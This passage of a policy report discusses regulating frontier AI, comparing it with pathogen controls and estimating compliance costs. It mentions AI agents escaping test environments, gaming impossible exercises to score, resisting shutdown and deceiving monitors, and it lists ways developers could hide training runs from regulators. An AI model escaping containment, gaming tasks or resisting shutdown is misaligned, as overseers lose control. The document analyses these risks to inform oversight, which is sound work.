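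The sponsors introduced the bill on 23 September 2026. Cappelletti thought it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, although several employees of leading AI companies supported it. Neither this bill nor the Hawley-Blumenthal bill had become law by early December, and each will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

The argument for a ban is strongest if the harm would be permanent. Fines and recalls are useless once people can no longer control a system. A company that wants to slow down also cannot easily do so while its rivals continue. A nationwide ban would remove the pressure from rivals in the United States. Foreign developers could continue, so the bill would also direct the government to seek international agreements, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office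 of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

The definitions are a serious problem. The summary's first definition covers any system that has, or could easily be modified to have, abilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, but it does not specify which humans. Models on sale in 2026 already do better than most people at a broad range of written tasks, so the ban might cover existing products if read literally, or nothing for years if the comparison is with the best expert in every field. Developers also cannot be sure what a model will be able to do until they have trained it, and by then they may have committed the offence.

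The second definition covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It describes the danger much better than the first, but nobody could safely run an experiment to prove that a system meets it.

Vague wording could also catch safety research. Sanders' office gave "subverting shutdown commands" as an example of a dangerous ability, according to Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI 'Superintelligence'*. Researchers sometimes train a small model to resist shutdown so they can learn how to detect and prevent this. A good statute would exempt such work if the model is below a stated size and the research meets stated containment conditions. Lawmakers could also define the ban by things a developer controls, such as how much compute it uses for training or whether it lets a model change its successor's training without human approval. Such a ban would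 be cruder, but developers could tell in advance whether they were breaking it.

### How the United States controls dangerous pathogens

Biologists have worked under rules like these for decades. In the United States, anyone who wants to keep anthrax, the Ebola virus or one of several dozen other listed pathogens and toxins must register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or the Department of Agriculture. The registration specifies the pathogens or toxins, the rooms and the people allowed access, and lasts up to three years.

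Everyone with access needs clearance based on an FBI check, which excludes, among others, people with certain criminal convictions. Inspectors visit before a laboratory is registered and can return without warning. The laboratory must immediately report a theft, loss or release, even if nobody falls ill.

Researchers also need specific federal approval for a few experiments, such as making a listed pathogen resistant to a drug that doctors use against it. Separately, institutions that receive federal research money for genetic engineering must have a biosafety committee of at least five people, two of them from outside the institution. The committee reviews an experiment's risks and the laboratory's precautions, and can require changes.

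| Pathogen control | Possible AI equivalent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Registration of agents and rooms | Registration of frontier models and the computers that hold their weights | A copy of the weights fits on a few portable drives |
| Staff clearance | Background checks for people who can copy weights or remove safeguards | Many staff and outside contractors may need access |
| Inspection | Unannounced attempts to break out of a test environment | Few governments have the necessary experts |
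| Committee review | A panel with outside members that reviews risky experiments | Experiments can change several times a week |
| Prior federal approval | Approval for a short list of dangerous experiments | Nobody has agreed on the list |

A list of pathogens is easier to write than a list of AI experiments, because anthrax is the same organism in every laboratory. But an AI regulator would have fewer organisations to oversee, since only a few companies train frontier models, while more than 200 organisations are registered to work with the listed pathogens.

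The pathogen rules also have limits. For about a decade, an Army laboratory at Dugway, Utah, shipped live anthrax samples that its staff thought they had killed. The samples reached nearly 200 laboratories. Dugway was registered and inspected, but its method for killing the bacteria was unreliable, and nobody discovered this until a private company found live bacteria in a sample in 2015. A review of paperwork would have missed the problem, because it would have found a procedure and signatures showing that staff had followed it.

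The rules on listed pathogens apply to everyone, but much of the committee system applies only where there is federal funding. AI developers mostly spend private money, so a similar system for them would need a statute.

### An AI experiment under review

Suppose Larkfield wants to run 1,000 copies of its unreleased model on hacking exercises for a week, with the safety filters off. Under rules like those for pathogens, the review might go as follows.

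Larkfield has already registered the model and the machines that hold its weights. Eight engineers will take part. One has not yet received clearance, so she can design exercises but cannot handle the weights. The experiment then goes to a committee of five, including a network security specialist and a hospital's head of computing from outside the company.

The committee asks what the agents could reach if they ignored their instructions. Larkfield's diagram shows no internet connection, but the security specialist notices that every agent can write to a shared software repository. An engineer mentions that about a third of the exercises may be impossible, which could lead agents to look for other ways to score. The committee asks Larkfield to make the repository read-only, remove the impossible exercises and keep a second set of logs on a machine the agents cannot reach.

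The filters will be off, so Larkfield also needs the regulator's approval. An inspector spends two days trying to get out of the test environment, fails, and allows a trial with 20 copies, none of which escapes.

A clean trial with 20 copies doesn't show that the full experiment would be safe. If each copy independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out, the chance of at least one escape is about 2% for 20 copies, 18% for 200 and 63% for 1,000. At that rate, Larkfield should expect a clean trial even though the full experiment would probably lead to an escape. The full experiment would be riskier still if the agents shared what they learned. The committee might reasonably approve 200 copies next, with a system that cuts the power if any machine tries to contact an outside address, and inspect again before approving more.

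Most experiments should not need all this. If a Larkfield researcher wants to train a small model to resist shutdown on one offline computer, a short form and a same-day answer from the committee's chair would be enough. The committee could also miss things. OpenAI's engineers overlooked the weakness in their own repository, and outsiders reading a diagram might have missed it too.

### Finding an undeclared training run

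Registration, notice and licences all depend on developers declaring their work, so a regulator needs a way to find those that don't. Large training runs are hard to hide completely because they need so many chips. If one chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, a run at the American states' threshold takes:

10^26 / (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 69 million chip-hours

With 50,000 chips running continuously, the run would take about 58 days. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, it would draw 70 megawatts, about as much as 50,000 American homes.

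A regulator could use records of chip sales and electricity connections to find the data centres large enough for such a run. It would then compare each operator's total computing capacity with its customers' declared jobs, as an auditor might do for a single developer. Suppose a cloud company has 100,000 chips, which supply 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. Its customers' declared jobs account for 130 million and idle time for 10 million. The remaining 76 million would be enough for an undeclared run above the threshold.

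The pattern of use can help explain the gap. Pre-training keeps thousands of chips working together for weeks, with heavy traffic between them and fairly steady power use. Demand from customers using a finished model usually rises and falls during the day. If the unexplained hours look like pre-training, the regulator can ask who rented the chips and inspect the job. The job may be a climate simulation, which can look much the same from outside.

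This method would miss several kinds of work:

- A developer could split a run among five cloud companies, each of which would see about 14 million chip-hours. Only a regulator that combined their records would notice.
- Reinforcement learning can look like ordinary customer use, because the model spends much of the time generating answers.
- A developer could train just below the threshold, or train a small model on a larger model's answers.
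- Removing a model's safeguards might take 10^22 operations, or about 7,000 chip-hours, which is roughly 0.003% of the cloud company's capacity.
- A thief could run stolen weights on chips in another country without training anything.

Regulators also need a legal right to the records. California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model. The state laws that followed put their duties on developers, so they don't require cloud providers to report a run that a company hides from the state. Compute records would make a very large pre-training run much harder to hide, but for smaller jobs a regulator would probably have to rely on inspections and on employees willing to talk.

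## What oversight costs legitimate research

The reviews, clearances and inspections that might have stopped the Hugging Face attack would also apply to much harmless work. Writing safety reports takes engineers' time away from experiments, and a student who must wait a month for permission may pick another subject. The frontier AI laws are too new for anyone to have measured these effects properly, so the best evidence comes from microbiology, phone apps and medical devices.

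### Who bears the costs

| Cost | What it looks like | Who mostly bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time | Safety engineers write filings and answer auditors | Large frontier developers |
| Delay | A finished model or a planned experiment waits for a check | Developers, and people who would have benefited sooner |
| Abandoned projects | A team drops work because the rules are costly or unclear | Small companies and academics, who seldom announce it |
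| Less openness | A developer keeps weights or results private | Outside researchers who build on published models |
| Movement abroad | A company launches its product or opens its next laboratory elsewhere | Workers and users in the place it avoids |
| Advantage to large firms | A smaller rival cannot afford the compliance staff | Start-ups that grow past a threshold |

The price of computing shows who is likely to cross the thresholds. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10^23 operations costs about $140,000. A run of 10^25 costs $14 million, and a run of 10^26 costs $140 million.

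A university group with a good grant could train a model that the EU counts as general-purpose. If the group published the model, it would have some copyright and documentation duties, though the AI Act waives some of the documentation for open-source releases. The group would be far below the threshold in the American state laws. A well-funded start-up could reach that threshold, but if it had few customers, the full duties would apply only in the EU.

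A company that moved its laboratory abroad would still have those duties, because the AI Act applies to anyone who sells a model in the EU. To escape them, it would also have to stop selling there. A company could escape a national ban on certain research, however, by doing the research in another country.

No frontier law covers academics who study open-weight models, but they would lose their material if oversight led developers to stop publishing weights. *AI Regulation Draws Fire From EU AI Act Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, argued in a July 2026 open letter that restricting such models would concentrate AI in a few closed firms. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells chips to the people who run open models, but the concern about academics is fair.

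### Anthrax and Ebola research after 2001

The United States tightened its controls on dangerous pathogens in 2001 and 2002, after letters containing anthrax spores killed five people. M. Beatrice Dias and three colleagues (2010) studied what happened to research on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus. They compared the number of research papers with the funding for each organism, before and after 2002. For comparison, they did the same for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium that the rules do not cover. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, gives the results:

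| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 82% |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 57% |
| *Klebsiella* (not covered) | 26 | 17 | 35% |

The Scientist's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* reported the anthrax figures, and a summary from CMU Portugal describes a two- to fivefold rise in research costs. Part of that rise would probably have happened anyway, because *Klebsiella* papers also became more expensive. If anthrax research had lost efficiency only as fast as *Klebsiella* research, it would have produced about 11 papers per $1 million after 2002. It produced three, so the unexplained increase in cost per paper is about 3.7-fold. For Ebola, the same adjustment leaves an increase of about 1.5-fold.

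The rules may not explain all of the remainder either. Morse points out that the study did not account for changes in the kind of research being done, the high price of animal experiments in secure laboratories, or universities charging more of their scientists' salaries to grants. Funding also rose sharply after the attacks, and a field that suddenly gets more money may spend it less efficiently. Morse worked for the CDC, which enforces the rules, and co-chaired the committee that designed the first version of them, but these objections are sound.

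Scientists published many more papers a year on anthrax and Ebola after 2002, so the security rules for listed pathogens did not shut the field down. New researchers entered, though many did not stay. International collaboration declined in anthrax research but not in Ebola research. In surveys from 2004 and 2005, about 40% of researchers working with the listed pathogens said they had spent research money on compulsory security upgrades, and over 20% said the rules affected their ability to collaborate. In a later survey, 93.4% of investigators thought the pathogens should be regulated, although many worried that an accidental violation could damage their careers.

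AI developers would face similar costs if a law required them to vet staff, secure unreleased weights and accept inspections. But most of the pathogen work depended on grants, so money spent on security left less for research, while a large AI company can pay for security out of revenue or investors' money. Papers per dollar would also be a poor measure for companies that publish little of what they learn. The comparison is closest for a university that wants to work with a frontier model's weights, because it would have to pay for a secure facility out of its research budget.

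### Apps after Europe's data-protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. More than a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the rate of new releases fell by 47.2%.

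The EU's data protection law reduced the number of successful apps as well as unwanted ones. The number of new apps that became successful fell by more than 40%, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union’s Data Protection Regulations*. Developers cannot reliably predict which apps will succeed, so a law that discourages projects with modest prospects also prevents some successful ones.

Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. These figures may be too low, because the survey could reach only developers who were still in business.

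The study had no good comparison group of unaffected apps, because GDPR covers any company that handles EU residents' data, wherever it is based. Something else that changed in Google's store at the same time could therefore have contributed to the fall. The study also estimates that consumers eventually lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps, but the estimate comes from an economic model and does not count the value of better privacy.

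The size of the GDPR effect probably does not carry over to frontier developers. If an app costs $4,000 to build and should earn $5,000, a compliance cost of $2,000 turns a small profit into a loss, and the developer drops the project. A company that expects to earn billions from a model will not cancel it over $15 million of compliance costs. The GDPR result is a better guide to the risk of extending detailed duties to developers of small models, who are more like app developers.

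### Approval delay for medical devices

A licence would impose a different cost, because a company would have to wait for permission. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), Ariel Dora Stern studied how long American regulators took to approve high-risk medical devices. The first company to seek approval for a new type of device waited about 7.2 months (34%) longer than the next company to apply. Stern estimated that this delay cost at least 7% of the total expense of bringing such a device to market.

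Approval times fell substantially once the regulator had published objective guidelines for a type of device, which suggests that the first applicant waited longer partly because the regulator was unsure what to ask for. Technical novelty did not explain most of the extra wait. Small companies were less likely to be first in a new category, which fits the idea that they find the long wait harder to afford but does not prove it.

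No American or European frontier law yet makes a company wait for approval. If one did, the first developers to seek approval would be in much the same position as the pioneers in Stern's study, because nobody has agreed on what evidence of safety to require. A seven-month wait would also hurt an AI developer more than a device maker, because a rival may overtake a frontier model within months, while a medical device may sell for many years.

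### What compliance costs in money

Few published estimates cover the frontier laws themselves. The four below come from organisations with different interests, and each measures something different.

| Estimate | Who produced it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| €6,000 to €7,000 per high-risk AI system, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification | The European Commission in 2021, when it was proposing the AI Act | Concerns uses such as hiring software, and predates the rules for general-purpose models |
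| 5,000 hours a year for all companies together, with at most 15 companies reporting | The US Commerce Department in 2024, when it was proposing a reporting rule for large models | Covers reports only, not tests or security, and the rule never took effect |
| €94,000 to €322,000 a year for an average start-up in the EU or UK, and €160,000 to €453,000 for small firms directly in scope | A February 2026 survey for ACT, a trade association of app companies | Counts losses from delayed AI launches, and does not isolate the frontier rules |
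| $300,000 to $600,000 for a limited audit, and $1 million or more for a moderate one | Brundage and colleagues, some of whom work for organisations that evaluate AI companies | Covers the audit fee but not the developer's own staff |

The two government estimates are low, and both came from bodies that wanted to adopt the rules. ACT lobbies against this kind of regulation, and Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple supplied more than half of its funding. Mills treats ACT's figures as industry estimates but finds their size plausible for compliance work. However, losses from a late product launch are different from compliance spending, and most of these start-ups will never train a frontier model.

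As a rough estimate, suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, employs 25 people on compliance at $400,000 each, spends $3 million on computing for extra tests and pays $2 million for an audit. The total of $15 million a year is 0.03% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, and 3% for one that has just passed the states' threshold of $500 million. The burden is proportionally heavier for smaller companies, but a company that can pay $140 million for a single training run can bear it.

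The loss of skilled researchers' time may matter more. A developer's best safety researchers are often the only people who can explain its tests to an auditor. If four of Larkfield's ten senior safety researchers spend half their time on filings, the company loses a fifth of its senior safety research, and it may not be able to hire replacements however much it offers to pay.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

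On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed training its next model, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage from his essay. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, mainly to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. No incident prompted the decision. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

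The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calculated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026) adds in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the true figure is probably slightly higher.

Six weeks is how long one training run has to wait, and two to three days is how much later a certain level of ability arrives. The forecast assumes that research continues during the wait. Anthropic's staff can still invent better training methods, improve their existing models and use those models to speed up their work. They can then apply what they have learned to the postponed run.

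A simplified calculation gives a similar answer. Suppose the main thing Anthropic loses is six weeks of help from the new model, and that this model would have made its research 6% faster than the existing one does. The loss is then:

42 days × 0.06 ≈ 2.5 days

If the new model would have made research 50% faster, the loss would be 21 days. If all research had stopped, it would be about 42 days. The estimate depends heavily on how much of the work continues and how much better the new model is. The AI Futures Project's own model is far more elaborate, but it also relies on assumptions about both.

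The group has also estimated the effect of stricter measures. One is a waiting period before a developer may use each new model for research on more capable models. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, and Amodei has proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. Another is a cap on the share of computing power that goes to such research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes such a cap.

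| Measure | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| One six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
| 14-day wait for every new model | AI research becomes fully automated about 2 weeks later, and nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months later for AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months for white-collar work |
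| 15% cap on computing for capabilities research, from January 2027 | An "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, comes about a year later |

A two-week wait has a bigger effect than a six-week delay because developers would repeat it for every model, when each new model would speed up research considerably. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result is not independent confirmation.

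All of these figures are forecasts of something that has never happened. The AI Futures Project also favours pausing AI research as soon as possible, so it has an interest in finding that milder measures achieve little. Even if the estimate is right and the delay does little to postpone dangerous capabilities, it could still be worth having, because it gives Anthropic's security staff a full six weeks to protect the weights before there are any to steal.

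For a regulator, the calculation means that a large company loses little research from a short pause in one stage of development, but society also gains little time. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support a perplexity limit only alongside other measures, because a developer could manipulate the score and the limit would miss progress made after pretraining.

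Outsiders also have no way to check a voluntary delay. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might simply have needed its chips for something else at that point in its normal cycle. After Anthropic slowed some work in the summer, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". An auditor with access to compute records could at least determine whether the chips had moved to other work.

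### Rival countries and slower safety research

Opponents of stricter rules argue that careful countries will fall behind careless ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that announced the delay, Amodei (2026) rejected a complete pause, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He estimates that American models rarely lead Chinese ones by more than six to twelve months. A two-week review would use up 4 to 8% of such a lead if it stopped all progress, and much less if research continued. A pause of several years would use up all of it, which is why Lifland thinks a long slowdown needs an agreement with China.

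Supporters of moderate rules have two replies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and has other ways to slow China down. Security rules can also protect that lead, because a rival who steals a model's weights catches up immediately. Neither reply would justify a long pause by one country. A proposal described by Fudan University would have laboratories in several countries stop together, with verification, because a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind without making the world much safer.

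Slower development also postpones benefits. In September, Amodei wrote that his father had died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. A regulator that counts accidents but ignores delayed treatments will make bad decisions.

Rules can also hold back safety research. Morse cites critics of the American pathogen controls who warned that the controls might hinder work on vaccines and treatments and so leave people more vulnerable. In AI, a researcher studying how a frontier model deceives its monitors needs access to that model, so a waiting period that barred all internal use would delay this researcher as much as the engineers building the next model.

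Amodei's waiting period would apply only to work on improving capabilities, which avoids much of the problem. Larsen and Dean go further by proposing to shift computing towards safety. In their example, a developer cuts capabilities research from 64% of its computing to 19% and raises other research from 4% to 11%. But somebody has to decide what counts as capabilities research and what counts as safety research. A method for making a model follow instructions more reliably improves both its safety and its commercial value, and a developer would be tempted to label it as safety work. Auditors would need to read project descriptions and question staff as well as count chip-hours.

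### Who benefits from the rules

Large companies may support regulation because it burdens their competitors. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing AI development. Critics quickly accused them of trying to capture the regulator and of asking the government to stop work they could stop themselves, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026).

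Existing laws give this accusation limited support. Their heaviest duties fall on the largest developers, and the revenue test in the state laws spares most newcomers. Amodei also wants states to remain free to go beyond federal rules and opposes weakening companies' liability for harm, neither of which obviously favours Anthropic. Capture is more likely in the technical details. If a standard required embedded evaluators and a particular kind of secure data centre, Anthropic might already comply while a new competitor needed two years to do so. A regulator can reduce this risk by stating the result it wants, such as weights that a skilled attacker cannot steal, and letting developers use different methods if they can show that those methods achieve it.

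The companies' claim that they cannot easily slow down alone is plausible. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which each would prefer that everyone took more care, but each loses by going first. Suppose Larkfield and a rival both have to decide whether to spend two weeks on a safety test. Larkfield's expected profit is:

| | Rival tests | Rival skips the test |
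|---|---|---|
| Larkfield tests | $100 million | $60 million |
| Larkfield skips the test | $150 million | $80 million |

Whatever the rival does, Larkfield earns more by skipping the test. The rival has the same incentives, so both skip it and earn $80 million each, when both would have earned $100 million by testing. An expected penalty above $50 million for skipping would make testing the better choice whether or not the rival tests. A rule that applied to both companies would then leave them better off, provided the regulator can detect skipped tests often enough.

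Audits may also bring developers business. Brundage and colleagues argue that trusted audits would let customers and investors use AI with more confidence, especially in high-stakes sectors. They also want governments to require audits when buying AI. The argument is reasonable, but nobody has yet shown that audited developers sell more, and Brundage's institute promotes auditing.

Accidents can delay research for much longer than regulators do. In 1999 an 18-year-old volunteer, Jesse Gelsinger, died in a gene-therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. The government halted the university's trials, and investors and scientists left the field. The United States did not approve a gene therapy for an inherited disease until 2017, though scientific difficulties also caused much of that 18-year delay. According to Axios, Sam Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause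 its own model training. A better inspection of the test environment might have taken a few days.

### Reducing the burden

The American pathogen rules at first applied the same controls to every listed organism, which made work on the less dangerous ones needlessly hard. After a 2010 executive order, officials reserved the strictest security for 13 of the listed pathogens and toxins. AI laws already sort companies into tiers and could do the same for experiments. Compliance costs still jump at each threshold, but a state could soften this by applying transparency duties when a company passes $500 million in revenue and requiring an audit a year later.

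**Review deadlines.** Delays add up when each experiment depends on the one before. If a team runs 20 experiments in sequence and waits three working days for each approval, it loses 60 working days, or about three months. Letting low-risk work go ahead if the regulator misses a deadline would limit this delay. Dangerous work should still require explicit approval. American drug regulators accepted review deadlines in 1992 in return for fees that paid for more staff, and approvals became faster. But Daniel Carpenter and colleagues (2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons, though officials at the drug regulator disputed this. Regulators therefore need enough reviewers to meet their deadlines. Stern's results for medical devices suggest that publishing clear guidelines might save as much time.

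**Mutual recognition of audits.** A developer could soon have to explain the same test to Illinois, the EU and Australia. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends that states harmonise their rules to reduce this burden. Regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States already accept, to some degree, a single audit of a medical-device maker's quality controls. AI regulators could share the factual part of an audit, such as test dates and security findings, and each apply its own law to the facts. Because one careless audit would then mislead every regulator at once, each should keep the right to recheck.

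Every additional auditor is also another possible source of leaks. Secure computing could reduce that risk. Mills reported that Google DeepMind used it in August 2026 for a "double-blind" evaluation with partners that included Singapore's AI safety institute. The trial used a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, so it is unclear how well the method would work for a large model with many tools.

The California report, like Brundage and colleagues, supports a legal safe harbour for outside evaluators. The safe harbour should also cover honest paperwork mistakes, since pathogen researchers worried that an accidental violation could end a career. It should exclude anyone who publishes a working attack before the developer has had time to fix the weakness.

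A law that expires after, say, five years forces legislators to review whether it worked. But it also gives companies a reason to wait it out, and a busy or divided legislature could let useful protections disappear. Expiry dates suit technical details, such as compute thresholds and test methods, better than they suit the power to demand evidence. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that generally favours free markets, supports compulsory transparency as a starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The pathogen law uses a milder alternative to expiry, requiring officials to review its list of organisms at least every two years and allowing them to add or remove entries.

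Any such review will need data that nobody collects now. Regulators could ask each developer to record the hours it spends on compliance and the days each project waits for a decision. They could also survey universities and small companies every year about projects they have dropped, since abandoned work does not appear in filings and those groups may have no other reason to contact a regulator.
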